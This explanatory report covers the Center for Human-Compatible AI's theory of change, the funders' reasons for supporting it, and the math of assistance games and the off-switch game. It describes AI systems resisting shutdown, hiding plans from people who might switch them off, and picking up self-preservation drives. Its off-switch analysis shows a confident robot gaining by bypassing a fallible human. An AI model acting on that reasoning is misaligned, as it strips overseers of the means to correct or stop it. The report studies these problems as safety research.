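# The Center for Human-Compatible AI's theory of change and how it evolved

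## What is the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and how did it expect to make AI safer?

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, that studies how people can keep control of AI systems more capable than themselves. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard university textbook on AI, launched it in August 2016 (CHAI, *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, 29 August 2016). Open Philanthropy, the center's largest known funder, gave about $5.6 million for the launch. Researchers at three universities took part from the start, including Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths at Berkeley, Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern at Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja at Michigan (Open Philanthropy, *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible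 AI*, 2016).

CHAI is part of the Berkeley AI Research Lab, the university's general AI laboratory, by design. According to Russell's *Progress Report* (2020), the center had 9 faculty investigators, 18 affiliated faculty, 5 staff and around 30 graduate and postdoctoral researchers, of whom roughly 25 were PhD students. Its main support came from gifts by organizations and individuals. Its present size is harder to establish. CHAI's *Our People* page listed ten faculty in September 2026, but some of the biographies were years old, including one that still announced a move to Princeton in July 2018.

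A group this small cannot make the world's AI safe through its own output, so it has to change what other people do. A theory of change sets out the steps by which an organization expects its work to produce the result it wants. For example, a vaccination charity buys doses, clinics give them to children, the children become immune, and fewer of them die. Organizations write down each step separately because any one can fail while the others go well.

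### The problem of control

CHAI's argument uses a few ordinary words in a particular way. An objective is the goal that designers give a machine, such as checkmate for a chess program or an address for a self-driving car. In many learning systems, the objective takes the form of a reward, a number that rises when things go as the designers intended, and the machine learns whatever behavior makes the total largest. A preference is what a person would rather have happen, all things considered, including the many things nobody thought to write down.

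In the mission statement in *About*, CHAI gives its goal as to "reorient the general thrust of AI research towards provably beneficial systems", meaning systems that can be proved to benefit people under stated assumptions. CHAI reasons that AI research will probably lead to machines more capable than humans across a wide range of objectives. Humans cannot predict the solutions such machines will come up with, so some of those solutions may harm people, perhaps irreversibly. CHAI calls this the problem of control and says it aims to ensure that the harmful outcome "cannot arise", which is a much stronger aim than making it less likely. CHAI also acknowledges that what counts as beneficial depends on facts about humans, so computer science alone will not settle it.

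Unpredictability alone is not much of a threat, though. A chess program regularly finds moves its programmers could not have predicted, and this is not a problem because the moves serve the end they intended. The argument therefore depends on a reason to expect surprising solutions to serve the wrong end. In the 2020 report, Russell found that reason in what he calls the standard model, in which AI is built to optimize a fixed objective that is assumed to be complete and correct.

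Russell's example was social media. The systems that choose what people see on a platform may be designed to maximize "engagement", which a company can measure in clicks and minutes. The objective leaves out what users would want from the platform on reflection, because that is much harder to measure. If an infuriating post holds attention longer than an informative one, maximizing engagement favors showing the infuriating one. Russell also wrote that such systems had driven people toward extremes and eroded civility, a contestable claim for which he cited no study. The example doesn't depend on that claim, since it is only meant to show a machine doing exactly what its designers asked.

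### Six steps from a new model to safer AI

CHAI does not seem to have ever set out its theory of change as one connected argument. The chain below reconstructs it from claims in CHAI's progress reports, its mission statement and Russell's interviews. The numbering and order are this report's own.

1. AI built on the standard model becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable.
2. A new model, in which the machine is unsure what people want, removes the danger.
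3. Researchers turn the new model into methods that work in practice.
4. The AI research community adopts those methods.
5. Companies build their products with them.
6. Governments require AI systems to be safe.

Russell explained the first step most plainly in an interview with Piper (2019), in *AI could be a disaster for humanity*. Suppose people ask a machine to return carbon dioxide to its historical level. The easiest way is to get rid of the humans producing it. He argued that when an objective is stated wrongly, the better a system achieves it, the worse the result. Adding prohibitions does not help much, because a sufficiently clever system will find the gaps in them, as companies have always done with tax law. A system with a fixed objective also has a motive to hide its plans, since people who understood them might switch it off.

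This argument is persuasive, but it holds only if the machine can affect more of the world as it becomes more skilled. A better chess program does no more damage than a worse one because it can only move pieces. The worry applies to systems that can affect things their objectives leave out.

Russell himself has since raised a newer difficulty. In November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*, he told a conference that from the late 1950s until about 2020 researchers had tried to build machines that choose actions likely to serve their own interests, and that the field then "started just imitating human beings" by training on what people have written and said. On this account, the danger is that the machine picks up human drives, including self-preservation, from the people it imitates, even if nobody writes down a bad objective.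 The conclusion that capable AI is dangerous still stands, but the reason for it has changed, and CHAI designed its approach to address the earlier problem of badly specified objectives.

The second step is that remedy, a new model that Russell stated in three parts in 2020: the machine's objective is to help humans bring about the future they prefer, the machine is explicitly uncertain what those preferences are, and human behavior is evidence about them. Under the standard model, a designer writes the objective in advance and the machine takes it as settled, whereas under the new one the machine keeps receiving information about what people want while it runs. The center's main mathematical version of this is the assistance game, in which a human and a machine share one payoff and only the human knows what it is. Russell wrote that machines designed this way act cautiously, defer to people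 and allow themselves to be switched off. He also wrote that they are provably beneficial, with the important qualification "under some conditions."

Steps three and four look like the weakest parts of the plan, because each seems to depend on the other. In the 2020 report, Russell judged it unlikely that the broad AI community would abandon the standard model before seeing convincing evidence that the new one could replace it in practice. Producing that evidence meant rebuilding much of AI to allow for uncertain objectives, including search, game-playing, planning and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward). CHAI had a few dozen people and described itself as being in only the first phase of the work. It therefore needed help developing the new model from the same community that Russell thought unlikely to switch until the model was shown to work.

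The report outlines a partial solution. CHAI would pick a few applications, such as recommender systems, digital assistants and personal robots, and show that the new model worked better in them. Meanwhile, it would publish at the leading mainstream conferences instead of talking mainly to people already worried about AI risk, because, in Russell's words, "solutions are irrelevant if they are ignored". CHAI aimed to change the whole field from early on. Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*, an independent chronology, reports that CHAI described its first annual workshop, in May 2017, as a way to reorient AI toward provably beneficial systems.

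The fifth step relies more on building better systems than on moral concern. Russell expected industry in particular to be persuaded if the new model led to better systems. This is reasonable, since companies adopt better technology without needing to be convinced about extinction, but it assumes that the better systems will also be the safer ones. Elsewhere in the 2020 report, in a summary of a CHAI paper on robot obedience, Russell wrote that economic pressure toward efficiency tends to produce AI systems that sometimes ignore their users' instructions, so a system can evidently perform well without always deferring to people.

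Government is the least developed of the six steps. By 2020 CHAI had commented on a European checklist for trustworthy AI and on American guidance for regulating AI applications, and its only further policy plan was to keep engaging with the European Union. In *Progress Report*, Russell (2023) wrote that policy, for many years a hypothetical topic at CHAI, was becoming a reality. Law could in principle also replace the two steps before it, because companies that had to prove their systems safe before selling them would have a reason to want the new model even if it performed no better than the old one.

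### The shorter chain behind the funding

Someone could doubt most of this and still think CHAI worth funding. Open Philanthropy considered the center an important part of its efforts to build the field of AI safety for three reasons. An academic center would make it easier for researchers to learn about the subject, so more of them might make a career of it. It would also let people already in the field spend more time on it and do better work. And a well-funded center at a major university would secure the topic's place within machine learning and AI. Open Philanthropy also listed research topics the center might take up, such as learning human values from text and video, but none of the three reasons depends on those topics working out.

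So there is a second theory of change, with far fewer steps, in which a respected center makes AI safety a respectable subject, more capable people enter it, and the larger field makes AI safer. Founders Pledge made a similar case to other donors. Its recommendation, *Center for Human-Compatible AI*, describes three "pathways to impact": research, field-building and thought leadership. Founders Pledge put research first, but it also thought CHAI's ability to give the subject academic legitimacy was especially valuable, because the idea that AI might cause a global catastrophe was controversial.

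Russell held this view alongside the longer one. *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016), a launch notice published by the Future of Life Institute two days after CHAI's own, reports that he hoped to find excellent students and "start training the researchers who will take this forward". The institute had previously funded his work. Training researchers serves both chains. If the new model disappoints, the long chain fails at its second or third step, but the short one can still succeed through a former student who works on something else and has never used an assistance game.

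The short chain is this robust because its last step is vague. It ends with a bigger and better-regarded field, but leaves open what that field will discover and whether the companies building AI will use those discoveries.

### What the documents can support

The fullest sources are CHAI's progress reports of 2020, 2022 and 2023. Russell and the center's staff issued all three jointly, so they represent the center's views better than his interviews do. They were written for donors and the public, and they cover publications, prizes and invited talks at length but include little about what went badly. They do contain real concessions, such as the one about "some conditions", but these tend not to reach donors. Founders Pledge, for example, credited CHAI with a proof that its approach leads to beneficial systems that are "necessarily deferential to humans", and mentioned no conditions.

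*CHAI Progress Report* (Russell, 2022) reprints the opening pages of the 2020 report almost word for word, including the headcount and a reference to the center's "first four years", although nearly six had passed. CHAI later reports in the same document that it had added eight affiliated faculty and eight graduate students since mid-2020, so the staff figures are good evidence for 2020 but not for 2022.

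The funders' pages have a different weakness. Open Philanthropy let Berkeley staff review its 2016 page before publication, which probably made it more accurate but may have softened any criticism. The page for its later, larger renewal grant is only a few sentences long. In it, Open Philanthropy said the grant was meant to expand research and student training, but did not assess the first five years. Founders Pledge is not an independent check either, since it drew on Open Philanthropy's research and had received unrelated grants from it.

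CHAI has no known formal logic model, a chart funders often request that links activities to outputs and outputs to results. It also has only three known public annual reports, from September 2020, 2022 and 2023, each following on from the last. On 1 December 2026, the "Annual Reports" menu on its website offered only the most recent, which covers May 2022 to May 2023. CHAI may have sent its donors private reports before 2020 and after May 2023. The first detailed public statement of the center's reasoning therefore dates from four years after its founding, when Russell and his colleagues already knew which of their early projects had produced results. The period after May 2023, for which there is no known public report, includes most of the time in which large language models became the dominant form of AI.

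## Why did funders support the center, and how did their reasons change?

The center probably would not have been founded without Open Philanthropy's first grant. According to Open Philanthropy, Russell did not plan to announce a center without substantial new money. He already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the US military's research agency, DARPA, and $1.5 million from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity. But the Leverhulme money covered ten years, and he had committed most of the combined total or soon would. He had also applied to the US National Science Foundation for roughly $7 million to $10 million. That decision was months away, and Open Philanthropy chose not to wait for it. Open Philanthropy knew of no other funder likely to give a large sum soon.

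In August 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years, or about $1.1 million a year. Russell thought that a fully funded center could spend between $1.5 million and $2 million in its first year and later around $7 million a year. By his estimates, the grant would cover more than half of the center's first-year spending but about a sixth of its later annual spending. Open Philanthropy hoped the long commitment would help Russell recruit.

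### A bet on a field and on one professor

Open Philanthropy's three main reasons for the grant were all about building the field of AI safety. As evidence that a center was a good way to do this, it gave an impression from its own unfinished study of field-building that philanthropists who succeeded in creating new fields had very often paid for new academic centers. But philanthropists who failed may also have often paid for centers, and Open Philanthropy gave no count of them, so the pattern is weak evidence that a center would make success more likely.

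Open Philanthropy also supported the center because of Russell himself. It knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic who was more focused on reducing the risks of advanced AI, and it thought him a good communicator with a good reputation throughout the field. I doubt the field-building case would have worked without someone like him, because a center run by an unknown researcher would have done much less to make the subject respectable. But this meant the plan depended heavily on one person's time and standing.

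The order of events also suggests that Open Philanthropy had the goal of building a field before it settled on a new center as the way to do it. It had talked to Russell several times about supporting his work, but they began discussing a center in concrete terms only after Open Philanthropy made AI risk a major priority for 2016.

Open Philanthropy did not fund the center specifically to develop assistance games. Russell and his colleagues had released their first paper on the idea, then called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in June 2016, two months before the grant, but Open Philanthropy's page does not mention it. The page lists topics the center "may focus on", including goals that contain vague terms such as "health", the inconsistency of human values, and trade-offs between different people. Some of these are close to assistance games, but researchers could work on any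 of them without accepting Russell's new model.

### What would count as success?

This makes the grant hard to judge by the standard CHAI set for itself. Even if assistance games failed as a research direction, Open Philanthropy could still get most of what it had paid for. CHAI could also find a sound theory that nobody outside Berkeley takes up, which would be a scientific success but a poor result for a funder trying to build the field.

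The two are not fully independent. Open Philanthropy also wanted higher-quality research, and a center that spent years on an idea its peers thought hopeless would eventually lose the standing that made it useful. But much of the research could fail and Open Philanthropy would still have a case for funding the center.

Open Philanthropy hoped that more researchers would work on AI safety "than otherwise would have," but this is hard to assess because nobody can observe how many would have done so without CHAI. Interest in AI safety rose for many reasons after 2016, so the field's growth is only weak evidence of the center's influence.

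Open Philanthropy wrote down one prediction that it could check. It gave a 50% chance that in two years, by August 2018, the center would both be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reputation in the field that at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers considered reasonably good. As far as is known, Open Philanthropy has not published the result.

The spending condition looks like a close call. At the end of 2018, CHAI had a budget of about $3 million for the following year, but it spent $2 million in 2019, which was exactly the threshold but a year after the deadline. No figure for 2018 is public, so the center may have reached the threshold on time. The reputation condition seems more likely to have been met, given that Open Philanthropy kept funding the center, though its advisers' opinions are not public. I would guess that the forecast was slightly more likely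 to fail than to succeed, mostly because CHAI tended to spend less than it budgeted.

Even a clear answer would settle little. The forecast tested whether a respectable institution would exist after two years. It had no condition about how many people entered the field or what they discovered, and a funder can help meet the spending condition by giving more money.

### From founding a center to removing bottlenecks

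The next grants addressed much smaller problems. Several went through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that hires people and buys services for university research groups. The table lists the grants of known amounts for CHAI's work and for Russell's book.

| Date | Paid to | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | UC Berkeley | $5,555,550 over five years | Launch the center |
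| July 2017 | BERI | $403,890 | Support services for CHAI, and BERI's core staff |
| January 2019 | BERI | $250,000 | Machine learning research engineers |
| November 2019 | BERI | $705,000 over two years | One year of machine learning researchers and two years of support for CHAI |
| 2019 | UC Berkeley | $200,000 over two years | Research by graduate students and postdocs |
| After November 2019 | Press Shop | $17,000 | Publicity for Russell's book |
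| 2021 | UC Berkeley | $11,955,246 over five years | Expand research and student training |
| After February 2022 | BERI | $500,000 over two years | Stipends, software and computing for interns |

These grants total about $19.6 million, and the launch grant and the 2021 renewal make up almost 90% of that. The total is probably higher, since Open Philanthropy also mentions a February 2022 grant without giving its size.

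Open Philanthropy, which had already given the university several million dollars, went through BERI for administrative reasons. *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, its page for the July 2017 grant, explains that universities often struggle to spend money flexibly on technical and administrative help. BERI had already built web pages and coordinated events for CHAI, and might later hire software developers or research illustrators.

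Open Philanthropy's January 2019 grant paid for research engineers. After talking to professors and students, the funder had concluded that CHAI "could make more progress with more engineering support". This was the first published reason for funding CHAI that was about speeding up the research itself. CHAI's plan depended on turning its new model into methods that worked in practice, which required people who could build and run large experiments, so Open Philanthropy may have been paying for that step. It did not say which projects the engineers would help or what counted as progress.

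Open Philanthropy extended the arrangement in November 2019, the date given in Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, an online record of the grant. It funded the machine learning researchers for one more year and the wider collaboration with CHAI for two, and gave no reason for the difference. A separate $200,000 grant to Berkeley supported students and postdocs, and Open Philanthropy described it only as a supplement to the launch grant.

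The smallest grant, $17,000, had the most obvious link to persuasion. It was for a publicity firm to promote *Human Compatible*, Russell's 2019 book for general readers, according to the funder's description reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Press Shop*. Open Philanthropy described the grant as following its November 2019 support, so it seems to have come after the book's release that October. The grant supported Russell's own book, which is not quite the same as supporting the center.

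### The renewal

Open Philanthropy's 2021 renewal was more than twice as large as its 2016 launch grant, but it published far less explanation. In 2016 it had set out a budget, the other sources of money, its view of Russell and a numerical forecast, and it published no equivalent of these in 2021. It may well have assessed the renewal carefully in private, and after five years it had less need to introduce the center. But an outsider cannot tell whether it thought that the three field-building hopes had come true, or whether it now valued CHAI for something else.

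The page also carries a note that Open Philanthropy updated the amount in April 2024, again with no reason given. By June 2022, Open Philanthropy had given CHAI over $17.1 million, according to *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in an online encyclopedia run by the effective altruism community (people who try to find the most effective ways of doing good, and who have funded much AI safety work). If that total covers only grants made directly to Berkeley, subtracting the other two grants leaves about $11.35 million for the renewal, and the 2024 update would have added roughly $600,000.

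CHAI was not obviously short of money at this point. It spent $1.65 million in 2020. In 2021 it planned to spend about $2.2 million but spent $1.25 million. The renewal alone was worth nearly $2.4 million a year. By the end of 2021 the center had about $11 million in cash and pledges, enough for around six years at its planned 2022 spending of $1.75 million, or close to five if it grew.

The pandemic explains much of the underspending in both years. But in the years for which figures are known, the center never spent close to the $7 million a year that Russell had projected in 2016. These figures may leave out money that BERI spent on CHAI's behalf, and they probably leave out most of the professors' salaries, so the real cost was higher. I still think the most likely explanation is that by 2021 something other than money was limiting CHAI, perhaps its faculty's time or the difficulty of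 hiring through a university.

That would also explain why Open Philanthropy kept giving money through BERI while Berkeley held a large reserve. The later internship grant, which Open Philanthropy first listed at $500,000 over two years, paid for stipends, software and computing. Open Philanthropy had earlier thought BERI useful for these sorts of expenses.

### How many funders checked for themselves?

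According to the same encyclopedia entry, CHAI had also received nearly $780,000 by June 2022 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on humanity's long-term survival, and over $120,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, the group of donor funds that includes the Long-Term Future Fund. The entry does not break down the second figure by fund or give either funder's reasons. Open Philanthropy had given about 95% of the total from these three sources.

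The funders also shared some staff. Nick Beckstead, who investigated the 2021 renewal for Open Philanthropy, had earlier run the Long-Term Future Fund while also working for Open Philanthropy. Counting funders can therefore overstate how many people had independently looked at CHAI. The overlap was not improper, and few people had the knowledge to do either job.

The clearest example is Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving. It recommended CHAI as one of four organizations in its work on safeguarding the long-term future. As evidence for research, the first of three pathways to impact, it cited CHAI's many papers, including three at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Founders Pledge inferred that these were among the AI safety papers that machine learning researchers had received best. Acceptance shows that the reviewers thought the papers competent and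 interesting, but NeurIPS accepts hundreds of papers a year, so it is weak evidence that CHAI was changing how the field thought.

For field-building, the second pathway, Founders Pledge pointed to internships, student funding and an annual workshop. It put the cost of an in-person workshop at about $1,000 per attendee, which comes to about $85,000 for the 85 people who attended in 2019. This is one of the few costs that any evaluator gave for a particular activity. Founders Pledge did not estimate the benefit, though it suggested that the meetings may help people form relationships and come up with ideas.

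The third pathway, thought leadership, consisted mostly of things Russell had done himself. Founders Pledge counted his book, his talks, his observer status at an international body on AI, and *Slaughterbots*, a short film he co-wrote against autonomous weapons. The film had more than 70 million views, but it is about people using weapons that choose their own targets. CHAI was founded to solve a problem in which nobody intends the harm, and it is unclear how much the film helped anyone understand that problem.

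Founders Pledge was open about relying on others' judgments of CHAI. It listed Open Philanthropy's high opinion of CHAI as its first reason for the recommendation. It cited the 2016 grant page for its statement that Russell was more focused on extreme risks than any comparable researcher. It deferred to one expert, Daniel Dewey, on whether CHAI was helping the field of technical AI safety grow, and he thought there was "some evidence" of a positive effect.

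As an Open Philanthropy employee, Dewey also investigated the 2017 and 2019 BERI grants and the $200,000 for students. For his view, Founders Pledge cited a set of suggestions that Open Philanthropy's staff wrote for individual donors in 2017, when the center was little more than a year old. A donor who read Founders Pledge's recommendation several years later was therefore relying partly on an early judgment by someone who had helped decide to fund CHAI.

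Giving What We Can, a charity that encourages people to give more and give effectively, then relied on the first two organizations. It does not evaluate individual charities itself. *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI)* explains that Giving What We Can used to recommend CHAI because Founders Pledge had evaluated it. The charity also cited the center's research output and Open Philanthropy's funding. It described the Founders Pledge evaluation as "highlighting its cost-effectiveness", although the public recommendation has no estimate of what a given donation would achieve.

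Giving What We Can later took CHAI off its recommended list because it had decided to recommend only organizations backed by evaluators it had examined and chosen to rely on. It found no fault with CHAI and still let donors give to the center through its website.

Three endorsements that all go back to the same few people should count for little more than one. That doesn't make the original judgment wrong, and it is sensible for a small evaluator to defer to a larger one with more expertise.

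### A reviewer who read the papers

The main exception was Larks, a pseudonymous writer on effective altruism and AI safety forums who published a yearly comparison of AI safety organizations from 2016 to 2021. In *2019 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, Larks likened his work to a securities analyst's. He read much of the year's research, organization by organization, and compared it with what each had spent, so that donors could see roughly what their money produced.

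His view of what would make AI safer differed from Founders Pledge's. He thought progress had to come from persuading AI researchers, and that good technical work would do this better than popular or political campaigns. He even suspected that taking policy arguments to the general public did more harm than good, because researchers might come to see safety as something hostile outsiders were forcing on them. On this view, CHAI's papers and its ties to mainstream AI would matter a lot, but much of what Founders Pledge praised as thought leadership would do little good or even cause harm.

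In 2017 he discussed two CHAI papers on whether a machine that learns human values would obey people and let them switch it off. He found both thoughtful, but neither convinced him that such a machine would naturally accept correction, or at least not as reliably as people would need. This was a criticism of CHAI's central idea, and it was more serious than any in the other evaluations. He still called the team promising and could imagine funding it. He gave mainly to two other organizations, partly because CHAI was not looking for money that year.

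His other reservation was that CHAI, though better than many safety groups at engaging with academic AI, also produced work with little bearing on existential risk (risk to humanity's survival or long-term future) because it was an academic center. Open Philanthropy would probably have accepted this. If the aim is to make safety a normal part of machine learning, some of the center's work has to interest people who do not worry about extinction. A donor who wants each dollar to go toward the worst risks would see that work as a diversion.

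People also disagree about whether research on today's systems will still help when AI is far more capable. In 2018 Larks contrasted CHAI with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that worked on more abstract mathematics. Donors had more reason to choose CHAI if they expected advanced AI to grow out of existing machine learning, because researchers could test their ideas as they went, and more reason to choose MIRI if they expected new problems to appear only with much more capable systems. Larks said he did not know how to weigh the two considerations.

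The great advantage of his method was that he looked at the work itself, and CHAI helped by sharing its finances in some detail. But the center produced far more papers than he could cover, so he warned that his survey understated its output. Comparing papers with budgets also makes a university group look more cost-effective than it is. CHAI's budget in 2020 was $1.65 million, against MIRI's $7.5 million, but Berkeley was presumably paying for many things that MIRI had to buy for itself. He also left out most field-building because it was hard to measure, although it was the main thing Open Philanthropy was paying for.

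He was also not entirely independent. In 2017 he disclosed that he had friends at CHAI, and in 2021 he told readers to assume that he might have a conflict of interest with any organization he reviewed. He measured the center's standing in the literature using someone else's citation count, which ranked CHAI second in technical AI safety for 2016 to 2020.

Others in the field were grateful for the comparisons. *Reflections on Larks' 2020 AI alignment literature review*, for example, begins by praising both how much he read and his willingness to draw conclusions for donors. CHAI is not known to have replied publicly to his doubts about its central idea. He stopped after the 2021 edition, later explaining that the work had become painful and that he could not tell how many people it helped. Nobody is known to have taken over reviewing CHAI, so its donors lost their most detailed outside review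 early in the five-year renewal period.

### As the 2021 grant runs out

The five-year renewal ends in 2026. As of early December, neither CHAI nor Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) is known to have announced a grant to follow it.

Open Philanthropy has kept supporting people connected with the center. Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley* records a gift of $775,000 in February 2025 to the InterACT Laboratory, led by Anca Dragan, one of CHAI's founding researchers. Open Philanthropy described the lab's purpose as enabling AI agents to work with, around, and in support of people, and did not mention CHAI. It may be starting to fund particular labs instead of the center, but one gift is not enough to tell.

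CHAI's students also have other sources of support. In November 2024, one of its PhD students won a place in a fellowship program that funds students working on cooperation and AI (CHAI, *Rachel Freedman selected as inaugural Cooperative AI Fellow*, 2024). The center was still asking the public for donations on its website in 2026.

The lack of an announced renewal is not strong evidence that CHAI is in trouble. If it spent about $1.75 million a year after 2021, its reserves would last into 2028, but they would be almost gone by now if it grew as planned in the earlier renewal. There are no known public figures for its spending since then.

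## Why would a machine that is unsure what people want be safer?

The second step of CHAI's theory of change is the claim that a machine's uncertainty about human preferences removes the danger. This claim is based on two short papers that Russell and three Berkeley colleagues released in 2016. Since then, CHAI's researchers and its critics have changed the papers' assumptions one at a time to see which conclusions still hold.

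### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) builds on inverse reinforcement learning, an existing technique in which a program watches someone act and works out what reward would make those actions sensible. The paper identifies two problems with using this technique alone to build a helpful machine. First, a robot that adopts the reward it infers from a person making morning coffee will try to get coffee for itself. Second, watching a person do a task efficiently can leave out things the robot needs to know, such as where the spare coffee supplies are.

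Their alternative was the assistance game, in which human and robot share one score. It has eight parts:

- the states that the world can be in
- the actions open to the human
- the actions open to the robot
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and both players' actions
- the possible values of a reward parameter, θ, which stands for what the human wants, stays fixed throughout the game, and is visible only to her
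- a reward function, which turns the state, the two actions and θ into a number that both players receive
- a prior, meaning the probabilities that both players assign to each starting state and each value of θ before play begins
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count

At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions and see what the other did. The robot can base its choices on the states and actions it has seen, but not on the reward, which would reveal θ. A solution is a pair of strategies, one for each player, with the highest expected total reward. The standard model is the special case in which θ has only one possible value, so the robot has nothing to learn about it.

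Games with private information are usually extremely hard to solve, because each player has to reason about everything the other might have seen. This game is much easier because θ is the only private information. Imagine a coordinator who sees whatever both players can see. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that specifies an action for every value of θ. The human follows the rule for her own θ, and the coordinator learns something about θ from her action. The coordinator, who exists only for the proof, turns the two-player game into a problem for a single planner who doesn't know θ. Researchers call this a partially observable Markov decision process and already have algorithms for it.

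Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that every assistance game converts in this way. The robot can therefore act optimally using only the current state and its current belief about θ, without remembering the whole history of play. This makes the problem exponentially smaller, but it can still be very large. With three possible human actions and ten values of θ, the coordinator has 59,049 rulebooks to choose from at every step. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), which tried to solve a much bigger game, the few earlier experiments had around ten or fewer reward parameters.

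### Why the human gains by teaching

A human who shares the robot's score has a reason to teach the robot, even though the game has no rule about teaching. In the 2016 paper's example, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. A robot that expects people to act this way concludes only that θ is below one half. Its average guess is about 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her, so she loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. In optimal play she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

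A robot that assumes people act as though it weren't there will misread people who are trying to teach it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared demonstrations designed to teach with efficient ones in a simulated navigation task, using 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences. The teaching demonstrations did better on every measure. Algorithms played both the person and the robot, so this shows what good teaching could achieve, not how well people teach.

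A robot that learns by passively watching a human also faces a limit, however skilled the human is. Suppose an action is the only sensible one under one goal, and one of two equally sensible ones under another. If the robot starts with even odds, seeing that action moves it to two-to-one odds in favor of the first goal and no further. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that such a limit appears whenever one goal's best actions are a subset of another's. In some games, a human can get past this limit in a single step by choosing actions for what they reveal, if the robot expects her to do so.

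The best pair of strategies works only if the human and robot can agree on it beforehand, which the 2016 paper acknowledges is infeasible. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) partly solves this problem with efficient procedures that let each side separately learn a nearly optimal strategy over repeated play. But the human still has to follow her part of the procedure, which real users may not do.

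### The off switch in numbers

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) applied the same idea to shutdown. A machine with almost any goal has a reason to stay on, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. They asked whether uncertainty about the goal would change that.

In their game, the robot is considering one action, and only the human knows what it is worth to her. The robot can act at once and bypass her. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for her to allow it or press the off switch.

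Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −8 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8, or 2.8 on average. If the robot waits and the human is perfectly rational, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10, or 6 on average. Waiting is worth 3.2 more because she prevents that much expected harm, and the robot waits because its only aim is to benefit her.

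But people make mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 6(1 − e) − 3.2e, or 6 − 9.2e. This is more than 2.8 only if e is below about 35%. Above that, she loses more by blocking good actions than she saves by stopping bad ones, so the robot serves her better by ignoring her.

The threshold falls quickly as the robot becomes more confident:

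| Probability that the action is worth +10 | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Human error rate at which the robot stops waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.8 | 6 | 35% |
| 0.9 | 8.2 | 9 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 9.82 | 9.9 | 0.8% |
| 0.999 | 9.982 | 9.99 | 0.08% |

At 99% confidence, the robot defers to a person only if they make fewer than one mistake in about 125 decisions, and few people are that reliable. Bypassing them helps them if the robot's confidence is justified, but otherwise it removes their means of correcting the robot.

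The calculations also leave out the time the human spends answering. At 99% confidence, waiting for even a perfect human gains only 0.08, so a robot that values her time at 0.1 per question will not ask. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, credit Freedman and Gleave (2022) with showing that the original results hold only if asking for human feedback carries no penalty.

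### What the theorems prove

The main theorem shows that if the human is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the robot's best alternative, whatever the robot believes. It is strictly better if the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. The reasoning is the same as in the standard result that free information cannot hurt a decision maker, since the robot learns from the human's choice whether the action is good.

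This depends on the robot treating her choice as evidence. If it assumes she presses the switch at some fixed rate regardless of the action's value, waiting for her only adds a random chance of failure. A robot that is already certain what she wants also has nothing to learn from her, and can only lose by her mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting is optimal for such a robot only if she is perfectly rational, a result that formalizes CHAI's criticism of the standard model.

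A further theorem covers humans who make more mistakes when less is at stake. The robot's belief about the action's worth is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Its incentive to wait is

σ² × r − |μ| × c

where r measures how strongly the human's choice responds to the action's true worth, and c is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. Greater uncertainty and a more responsive human favor waiting. A strong opinion in either direction counts against it.

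Later work removed some of the special assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any belief the robot might have and any pattern of human irrationality, and finds that five statistics determine the robot's choice. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) modeled the human as sending imperfect messages about her preferences, and found that the machine leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about those preferences. The table shows that uncertainty alone is not sufficient.

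Designers can't fix this by making the robot as unsure as possible. A car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not defer to the toddler, and a robot with no idea what its owner wants is useless. In the 2016 simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and its usefulness fell faster when it had more actions to choose from. A company selling assistants would therefore have some reason to make them more confident than is safe.

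The results also assume that the robot has the right prior, that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows, and that there is only one decision to make. In a longer game, a robot may prefer to stay on and make a second proposal after the human rejects its first. Giving the human a "wait" option as well as an off switch partly fixes this. All of these are theorems about idealized players, and proving things about engineered software is a separate, later goal of CHAI's.

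### What if the machine starts with the wrong beliefs?

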